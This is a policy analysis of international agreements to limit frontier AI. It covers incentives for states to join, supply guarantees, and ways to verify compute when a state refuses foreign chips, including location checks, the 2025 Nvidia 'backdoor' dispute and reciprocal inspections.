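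Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends that limits on frontier AI last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

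A state should find it easier to accept a five-year limit with a way out than a permanent one. But Finke acknowledges that if developers know when the limits are due to lapse, they can spend the final years preparing to race ahead.

### Changing an offer without raising its value

The acceptance rule from the discussion of dependence, V > pL + D, gives a rough way to compare changes to an offer. In the earlier example, the state refuses an offer worth 100 (V) because its expected losses total 110, with 60 from a 0.3 chance (p) of losing 200 in a cut-off (L) and 50 from harm to domestic industry (D).

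| Change to the offer | Expected loss from a cut-off | Harm to industry | Total cost | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 110 | 100 | Refuse |
| Guaranteed supply lowers p to 0.1 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 100 | Accept |
| A stockpile lowers L to 100 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Accept |
| Support for local industry lowers D to 30 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 100 | Accept |
| A larger benefit raises V to 120 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 120 | Accept |

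Smaller changes can work together. If the offering state lowered p only to 0.27 and D only to 44, the total cost would be 98 and the receiving state would accept.

Each change has practical limits. A stockpile is less useful for chips than for nuclear fuel, because stored chips go unused while newer ones make them obsolete. Support for local industry might be a technology licence or a promise to buy local parts, but the industry might then ask for more.

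If the offering state raises the value of its offer to a state that refuses, other states learn to hold out. Suppose nine of ten states would accept the original terms, and the offering state gives the tenth an extra 20 units of value. If the other nine find out and refuse until they get the same, the total extra rises from 20 to 200.

States might hold out for a supply guarantee too, but those that would lose little in a cut-off would gain little from one. Lowering the probability of a cut-off, p, from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth 40 to a state that would lose 200, but only 4 to a state that would lose 20. An extra payment of 20 is worth the same to both. The offering state can also include the guarantee in its first offer to everyone, so that no state gets it as a reward for refusing.

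Trade limits on non-members affect the rule much as a larger benefit would. If a state would lose 20 in trade by staying out of the treaty, joining is worth 120 compared with refusing. Trade limits do not reward holdouts, but they may make the state more afraid of depending on the treaty's leading members. If that fear raises p from 0.3 to 0.4, the total cost becomes 130, so the state still refuses.

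Withholding benefits to win signatures also raises a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies as transformative as advanced AI may become. If they are right, a treaty should not deny people medical AI because their government will not sign. One answer is to give health and education tools to everyone and reserve advanced chips for treaty members. Dennis and colleagues consider such narrow tools less risky to share than general-purpose systems.

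But a state that gets more without joining has less reason to join. If 15 of the 100 comes unconditionally, membership adds only 85. If the costs stay the same, a supply guarantee or a stockpile would still persuade the state to join, but support for local industry no longer would, because it leaves a total cost of 90.

### Guaranteed supply and enforcement

The threat to stop supplying chips is one of the main ways to enforce an AI agreement, and a supply guarantee weakens that threat. Suppose a member could gain 50 from a forbidden training run, and the other members would have an even chance of catching it and cutting off its chips. If the member would lose 200 from a cut-off, the expected penalty is 100, which is more than it would gain by cheating. If a stockpile halves that loss, the expected penalty falls to 50 and the member breaks even by cheating. If the guarantee rules out cut-offs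 altogether, the expected penalty is zero.

A better guarantee would allow a cut-off only after a proven violation. An honest member would then face a small chance of losing its supply, while a cheat would face a much larger one. Stockpiles, by contrast, protect honest members and cheats equally. Support for local industry has the same weakness in the long run, since a country that learns to make its own chips has less to fear from losing foreign ones.

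It is difficult to decide who should judge a violation. If the supplier does, the guarantee protects the recipient very little. An independent body would be more reassuring but might act slowly or reach no decision. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese representatives would have to agree before acting, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself, while smaller members could not. The nuclear fuel bank has a related problem, since it turns away countries in dispute with inspectors.

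*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, to establish enforceable guarantees of access to computing power and models, including binding access rights and clauses that keep a service running during a disruption. These measures would address the fear of being cut off, but the short paper does not explain when a supplier could lawfully stop serving a government that broke safety rules.

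The way a chip's controls work could matter as much as the wording of a guarantee. The draft treaty mentions chips that would stop working unless several members kept renewing their permission. Suppose three members each have an independent 10 percent chance of withholding permission for political reasons. The chance that at least one does is about 27 percent, almost as high as the original p of 0.3. If the chips stopped only when all three members agreed to disable them, the chance of a political cut-off would fall to 0.1 percent, but a country that broke the treaty could keep its chips running as long as one of the three refused to disable them.

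Guaranteed supply can also spread dangerous capabilities. A reliable government may lose power to one that wants AI for weapons or surveillance, and the new government would still receive the chips. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) tries to balance access with safety by combining economic redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could check what kind of work customers are doing, and that developers could at first offer powerful models only through a service they control. Both precautions reduce misuse, but they also restore some of the supplier power that worried the recipient.

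A state cannot rely on chips in every circumstance if others can switch them off. The least harmful compromise may be to guarantee computing power for running approved models but allow it to be withdrawn for large training runs. Hospitals and schools that use those models could then keep working during a dispute. But the same chips can often do both jobs, so someone would have to check how the recipient was using them.

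### Choice, local control and several suppliers

Governments that refuse one benefit may accept another. Dennis and colleagues expect some groups to prefer resources, others subsidised access to models, and others money for projects unrelated to AI. An offering state could therefore publish a menu of benefits with roughly equal value and let each government choose. A government that turned down chips but took a training programme would keep the treaty's benefits without increasing its dependence on foreign hardware. Its choice would also give the offering state a clue about why it had refused the chips.

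The items on the menu are hard to price. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries (LMICs)* (2025) proposes that the G20 set standards for valuing computing power, data and expert time. Such standards would need frequent revision as prices change. If the menu valued a batch of chips at 100 and their market price then fell to 60, almost everyone would choose the money over the chips. Some governments would use the money to buy chips without the treaty's conditions, unless the treaty also restricted ordinary sales.

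Local control would let the recipient's own officials or companies run the data centre under local law. This would make a sudden cut-off harder, especially if local engineers can maintain the equipment, but it would also make it harder for the giver to stop misuse. A treaty could require chips that report on their use to outsiders, but Dennis and colleagues recognise that such monitoring may undermine the independence the recipient wanted. Local control may also be incomplete, as in France, where the French-run cloud companies still need updates from Microsoft and Google.

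Several suppliers can protect a recipient better than one supplier's promise. If each of two suppliers has a 30 percent chance of cutting the recipient off, and their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 9 percent, which is slightly better than the guarantee in the table. This works only if the recipient can move its work between them, which may require different software.

A recipient's two compute suppliers may not be independent of each other. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that about 75 percent of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States. A data centre elsewhere may also depend on American chips and export licences, so the US government could interrupt both supplies at once.

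Bioni and colleagues want like-minded countries to pool their computing power, starting with a shared data centre for public-interest research and moving on to advanced models. A memo featured by the Paris Peace Forum argues that countries other than the United States and China can still afford frontier training if they work together, but that the chance is disappearing. It cites more than €20 billion of existing and planned European computing centres. A joint supplier would give smaller countries another choice, though its members might disagree about whom to serve. It would also add another frontier developer, which could increase the competitive pressure that an AI treaty is meant to reduce.

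### When to deliver and whether to set a deadline

A treaty can release benefits in stages, so that neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. For example, an offering state could promise 100,000 chips in four deliveries and send each one after the recipient had opened another group of data centres to inspectors. If either side broke its promise, the other would lose at most one stage. Matched steps might reduce the fear of going first, which motivated one Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan.

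The recipient could still take three deliveries and leave with 75,000 chips. The draft treaty would prevent this by making a departing member surrender its chips, but this also makes membership riskier. A state that quarrelled with the treaty's leaders might lose hardware it had bought before joining as well as its future supply. If that raised L from 200 to 300, the total cost of the original offer would rise from 110 to 140. A clause covering only the chips the state received through the treaty would be less frightening.

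A clause that gives existing members any improvement offered to a new member would discourage states from waiting for a special deal. In the example with ten states, giving one more state an extra 20 would raise the total by 200. The offering state would therefore have a strong reason to refuse, and holdouts would know this in advance.

But if the terms never get worse, a cautious state can let others test the treaty and join later, losing only the benefits it would have received in the meantime. The clause also makes it harder to give one state something extra when it needs it. A treaty could allow exceptions for a documented need, such as a country's lack of reliable electricity, although governments would then compete to document their needs.

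A deadline puts more pressure on a state that is waiting for a better offer. If joining now is worth 10 to the state and it expects joining next year to be worth 30, it may hold out. A firm deadline removes that expectation. But the members of a safety treaty usually still want the state to join after the deadline, and everyone knows it. The offering state may have to reopen the offer, which would make its next deadline less convincing. A rushed government may also sign without the domestic support it needs to keep its promises.

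The offer would be more credible if only part of it expired. Early members could help write the technical rules or choose first from a limited supply of chips, while the basic benefits stayed open to everyone. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN, so many governments might value a role in making the rules. States that joined late could fairly complain if those early decisions were hard to change.

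### Which states have to join

A treaty that needs every state's signature gives each state a veto. Suppose ten states would each gain 30 from such a treaty. The last to sign could demand almost all of the 270 that the other nine stood to gain. If eight signatures were enough, the other nine could go ahead without that state, and it could demand no more than its membership was worth to them.

Finke applies similar reasoning to the end of a treaty. If the limits could end only after a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state could keep them in force by staying out. Finke also suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the move to the next phase if unanimous agreement looks too unlikely.

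If a treaty starts without every state, a state outside it can enjoy the safety that the members' restraint provides without accepting any limits itself. That state may also be the one most likely to build a dangerous system, so which states sign matters more than how many do.

The United States and China are essential to any treaty that limits the most advanced AI. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an American pause without China might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both stopped, anyone else might take a couple of years to reach the same point. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are also important because they control parts of the chip supply chain, and the United States has needed their cooperation for its export controls.

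Most other governments mainly want access. A treaty can take effect without any one of them, so each has little bargaining power. A government may still refuse an offer because it fears dependence. Supply guarantees, a choice of benefits and support for local industry are meant for governments in this position.

A treaty may not be able to ignore them for long. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Many more countries could manage a run of that size, so a treaty that began with a few members would have to keep recruiting others or stop the research that lowers the requirement.

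### Why benefits may not persuade a leading AI power

The same benefits mean much less to a leading AI power. The United States already has the chips and models that a treaty would share, and would probably supply many of them. China has more to gain from better chips, but it has its own industry to protect and has kept out most of the American chips it could have bought. A place in a shared data centre would hardly compensate either country for giving up a chance to lead.

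*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares joining an agreement with racing. A leading state may prefer to race if it is likely to win, values winning highly and sees little danger of catastrophe. The paper finds that joining can still make sense for a state with an 80 percent chance of winning, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the danger of catastrophe.

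A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the risk of catastrophe can determine whether a leading state joins an agreement. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 100 to the state, winning the race is worth 150, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. The state has an 80 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 150 = 108, so the state stays out. If the chance is 20 percent, racing is worth only 96, so the state joins. Evidence about the danger of advanced AI could therefore influence a leading state more than a larger share of the benefits would.

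The lagging state could also offer concessions. In this example, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, it would need to offer something worth more than 8 to persuade the leader. A concession on trade or security might be worth more to the leader than anything to do with AI. But the leader might then exaggerate its confidence in winning to get a larger concession.

Dennis and colleagues also suggest that a dominant United States might share some of its gains with a rival to reassure the rival that its basic interests were safe. But they cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages a lagging state to race when it would otherwise have given up. Money or finished products would carry less of this risk than chips and training methods, but a rival that wanted to develop AI itself might refuse them.

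These calculations all assume that the other side will keep the agreement. If the leader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will cheat and win, and values that outcome at nothing, the agreement is worth 75 to it instead of 100. The concession of 8 is then far too small, and better inspections might do more to persuade the leader than any benefit the rival could offer.

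## Verifying an AI agreement when a state refuses foreign hardware

Most ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement begin with chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it depends on physical hardware that officials can detect and count and that only a few companies can make. A state that builds its own chips or keeps foreign ones out reduces that advantage. Its reasons may be unrelated to the agreement, but the other members will still know less about what AI models it could train.

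### What each method loses

Sales records are the easiest to collect, because a seller knows how many chips it shipped and to whom. A government that licenses exports can require more information. Besides the laboratory tests, the American rule on H200 exports in the Federal Register requires exporters to certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures. Every legally exported H200 therefore creates records outside China.

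Chips often can't be traced past their first buyer. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's other customers. When a state uses domestic chips, foreign verifiers may not even know about the first sale, because the chipmaker reports to its own government.

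A state that designs its own chips but has them made abroad would still appear in the foreign factory's records. In November 2026 Washington restored restrictions that stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made by TSMC or Samsung. The restrictions limit China's supply, but they also leave more of the remaining production in Chinese factories, whose output outsiders can only estimate. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, the splitting of one supply chain into several, among the problems with governing AI through compute.

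Belfield proposes a register that would give every advanced chip a unique number and record each change of custody after its first sale, with random audits to check the records. This is manageable while a handful of companies make nearly all the chips. If a domestic chipmaker numbered only some of its output, outsiders would have no independent sales figure to compare with the register.

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, look for tampering and compare what they find with the operator's usage reports. Belfield also describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit for checking chip use remotely. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that the chip was busy with unreported work. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, but has to know how quickly an idle chip would answer. For an unfamiliar domestic chip, the manufacturer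 may be the only one who knows that.

Of the ways to verify an agreement, monitoring energy use depends least on who made the chips. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Grid records or satellite images of power lines and cooling equipment could reveal a site that size, whatever hardware was inside. Estimating its computing power is harder because chips differ in efficiency. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs one kilowatt including cooling, it holds 100,000 chips. If those are domestic chips that do half the work of foreign ones for the same electricity, they have the computing power of only 50,000 foreign chips. Energy data also cannot distinguish training from inference very reliably, and many small sites are harder to notice than one large one.

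Refusing foreign hardware most weakens verification that relies on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip that report or limit its use. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, and controls that would let a risky training run go ahead only if several parties approved. These mechanisms don't cover chips made without them, and a government that refuses foreign chips decides for itself whether its own will include them.

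### How coverage can fall without anyone breaking a rule

If a country had 100 equally powerful chips and 90 were on a register, the other ten would be too few for a forbidden training run that needed 30. Inspectors who could test 20 of the 100 chips at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one unregistered chip, but only if they had access to every place where the country kept chips.

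A second country starts with 40 registered foreign chips and four unregistered domestic ones, so the register covers 91 percent of its chips. Over the next few years its domestic stock grows to 60 while its foreign stock stays at 40, and coverage falls to 40 percent. No chip has left the register, but the country now has 60 unregistered chips, enough for two of the forbidden runs at once.

The figure understates coverage if domestic chips are weaker than foreign ones. If each has half the power of a foreign chip, the 60 domestic chips count as 30, and coverage is 57 percent. Outsiders would also have to guess how many domestic chips there are. An estimate of 40 to 80, each as powerful as a foreign chip, would put coverage between 33 and 50 percent.

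Importing more registered chips is a poor way to restore coverage. With 60 domestic chips unregistered, the country would need 540 registered ones to get back to 90 percent. Registering 50 of the domestic chips would also bring coverage to 90 percent, so an agreement with a state that makes its own chips has to cover domestic production.

### The backdoor dispute of July 2025

American lawmakers wanted location checks to stop smuggling, not to verify a treaty. House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text dated 15 July, listed acceptable methods including periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that kept secure control of the chips, and automatic location checks known as pings. The White House's AI Action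 Plan, published on 23 July, also recommended location checks.

In a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a ping can confirm that a chip is near the server but cannot prove that it is somewhere it should not be.

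The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July, about two weeks after Washington let the company resume H20 sales. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It pointed to the American lawmakers' call for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting materials.

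Nvidia answered the same evening. In an email quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it told a Chinese newspaper that the chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Geopolitechs also points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The next day Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, called the summons consistent with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

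The regulator had combined a proposal about future chips with a claim about chips already on sale. The bill had not passed Congress, so it could not have put anything into the H20. The regulator attributed the claim about existing chips to unnamed experts. It also treated tracking and shutdown together, although a chip can help show its location without giving outsiders a way to turn it off.

Nvidia could not easily prove its denial. A chip like the H20 contains tens of billions of transistors and runs software that Nvidia updates, so a buyer who finds nothing suspicious can be only partly reassured. Neither side appears to have published a technical examination that would settle the matter.

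### Why the same function reassures one side and alarms the other

A location check is useful to the seller only if the chip's owner cannot fake the result. The buyer can object to that restriction because its data centres would contain equipment that someone else controls and its own engineers cannot alter. Giving the buyer full control over the function would remove the objection, but it would also remove most of the seller's reassurance.

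The buyer may also worry about later changes. An update could give location-reporting software other functions, and a government that can demand location reports can pass a law demanding more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes is weaker. It says only that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which would stop the chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause does not prohibit a company from adding one, and Congress could change it.

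The checks in the August 2025 amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The text has no matching requirement for chips in American data centres, so a Chinese official could reasonably call the checks surveillance rather than mutual verification.

None of this depends on whether Chinese officials really feared remote shutdown. A government with that fear would have summoned Nvidia, but so would one that wanted a respectable reason to send customers to Huawei. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials urged companies to buy domestic chips during a security review of Nvidia's chips. That advice fits protectionism well, but a government worried about security might also give it until the review was finished.

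An offer of inspection could help show whether a government is refusing a chip because it fears a backdoor or because it is protecting an industry. A government that feared a backdoor should want its engineers to examine the chip, and should worry less if they found nothing. One that was protecting an industry would have reason to prolong the examination or find a new objection. The test is imperfect because a careful engineer might also remain unsatisfied for a long time.

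It may not matter much to the people drafting an agreement whether a refusal is sincere. A sincere government has reason to refuse hardware with a one-sided function, and an insincere one can use that function as an excuse, so making it two-sided would help in either case. An insincere government would still have its original motive for refusing, but it would have to defend that motive openly.

### Location checks from 2025 to December 2026

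The August 2025 text would have required location checks within a year of enactment, using technology that was already feasible when the bill became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while the bill history records 42 votes to none. The week before the committee's approval, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

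In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the Act's March text, which asks, as far as practicable, for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The text still permits periodic audits, among other methods. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to treaty inspections. However, Commerce officials would choose the method, so they could insist on random visits.

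The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the chip-tracking requirements in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia did not comment.

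By the end of November, Nvidia was using a form of location check itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The software assesses location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

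This supports only part of the Chinese regulator's claim. Nvidia's chips can evidently help to show where they are, but operators knowingly install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and none of these reports describes it as a way to shut chips down. Nvidia has also released the tool as open source, so a suspicious buyer can read at least that part of the code.

The tool's coverage is still small, since a single large data centre can hold four times as many chips as it monitors. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait,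 or Hong Kong from Shenzhen, where Beijing's import limits begin. An unpowered chip in a warehouse cannot respond to a location check.

Congress had not made any of this compulsory by early December. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill was likely to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to MeriTalk, the House passed its own defence bill that month by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stalled. The Megaspeed affair then gave the measures new support. On 3 December Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive in late November, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days later McGuire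 expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

If the Chip Security Act passes, American officials may become more willing to approve exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes this argument for location checks, which it thinks would free the Commerce Department from choosing between broad bans and widespread smuggling. The argument holds only if buyers accept the checks, and China has already cited a proposal for them as a reason for suspicion.

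### Devices that both sides can trust

Researchers have proposed replacing the seller's security function with a device that the parties design together. Each side would study the plans and build or buy some of the devices. They would choose at random which ones to install and which to take apart, so that anyone who tampered with a few would risk discovery. Beginning in 2007, British and Norwegian scientists tried something similar for nuclear disarmament. They jointly designed a detector that could check a closed container for plutonium and show only a green or red light, without revealing the details of a warhead.

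A device for AI chips would be harder to agree on, since it would have to keep up with new chips every year or two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes agreements in which devices only report compliance from those in which they enforce the rules automatically. A government that fears a cut-off should find the first kind much easier to accept, but the other members would then have to respond to a violation after it had begun.

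Joint design removes the Cyberspace Administration's 2025 complaint, because Chinese engineers would know what was in the device. To cover domestic chips, the refusing state would also have to put the device in its own products, and other members would have to inspect its factories to confirm that it did.

### Monitoring outside the chip

Equipment attached to a data centre's network or power supply can work with any manufacturer's chips, which makes it the most promising solution to the coverage problem. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas many inference jobs can run on small groups of chips that hardly communicate. A device that measured only the volume and pattern of traffic could therefore help distinguish training from inference without reading the data.

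The measurements would be less certain than a report from inside the chip. Some inference now also uses large groups of chips, and new training methods may need less communication, which could make training and inference harder to tell apart. A state might fear that the equipment was copying its models or exposing a military system. The parties could address this fear by building the equipment jointly and letting only a yes-or-no answer leave the building, though each precaution gives inspectors less information to investigate if something looks wrong.

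External monitoring also works only at sites that inspectors know about. They would have to look for other sites using energy records, satellite images and reports from employees. In the earlier example, if 45 of the 60 domestic chips were at declared sites, monitoring every chip there would raise coverage from 40 percent to 85 percent. The remaining 15 chips would be too few for the forbidden run, so partial coverage could still be useful if the limit was well chosen.

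### Equal inspection

Under New START, the nuclear treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Because the inspections were mutual, neither could describe them as supervision by a superior. Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991 by creating a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check nuclear plants in the other. A comparable AI agreement would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones.

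Reciprocal checks would weaken the case for refusal more directly than any assurance from Nvidia. They would also be unpopular in Washington, where officials and companies would worry about theft of models and chip designs. American lawmakers have so far shown interest only in checks on exported chips, so the Chinese government has had no reciprocal offer to accept or reject.

An equal number of visits would reveal more about the country with fewer sites. If one country had 50 large data centres and the other had ten, ten visits a year could cover every site in the second but only a fifth of those in the first. Negotiators could instead set the number in proportion to computing power, but the country with more computing power would then have to accept more visits. Inspections can also stop easily. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic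 and never resumed them.

### Checking whether a refusal is real

A state might point to its low chip imports as proof that it has little computing power and needs little inspection. Other governments should check that claim against the state's imports through every route, its use of data centres abroad and its domestic chip production.

Import figures are the obvious place to start. The exporting and importing countries each keep records, and a large difference between them can reveal chips in transit or storage, or errors in one set of figures. Hong Kong complicates the comparison for China, as the reported stockpile there showed. Neither country's records correctly identify smuggled chips. McGuire considers how many there are the most important question from the December hearings, and Huang did not answer it.

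Renting computing power abroad can make up for much of the hardware a state refuses to import. For example, a country's companies might import 100 chips a year before the government announces a refusal. Afterward, official imports fall to 20, but companies rent the equivalent of 50 chips abroad and get another 20 through intermediaries. Their access to foreign computing power has fallen by 10 percent, but an analyst who looked only at customs figures would conclude that it had fallen by 80 percent.

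Chinese companies were still seeking foreign computing capacity in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays three unnamed people's account that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity overseas before American rules tightened. Smaller AI developers were considering the same in Southeast Asia. Beijing had therefore done more to restrict where its companies used American chips than to stop them from using the chips at all.

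Chinese companies might later rent fewer chips because sellers cut them off, so a fall in renting would not show that China had begun to refuse rentals too. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, writes that early in November Nvidia asked its partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. After the new American rule took effect, some sellers went further and told cloud providers that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. In the example, if sellers cut off all 50 rented chips, the country's access would fall from 90 chips to 40 without its government having refused any of them.

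The American rule may at least produce better records, because officials would learn from each licence application who the customer was and how much computing power it wanted. But if potential applicants expect a refusal, few will apply, and arrangements that officials cannot count may replace legal rentals.

Domestic chip output is the hardest part to check. Outsiders can estimate it from the chipmaking machines a country has bought, its supply of high-bandwidth memory and the electricity its data centres use, and each estimate depends on different assumptions. If all the estimates were far above the computing power the state had declared, other governments would have grounds to ask for an inspection. A state that wanted to be believed could invite inspectors to follow a sample of its chips from the factory to the data centre.
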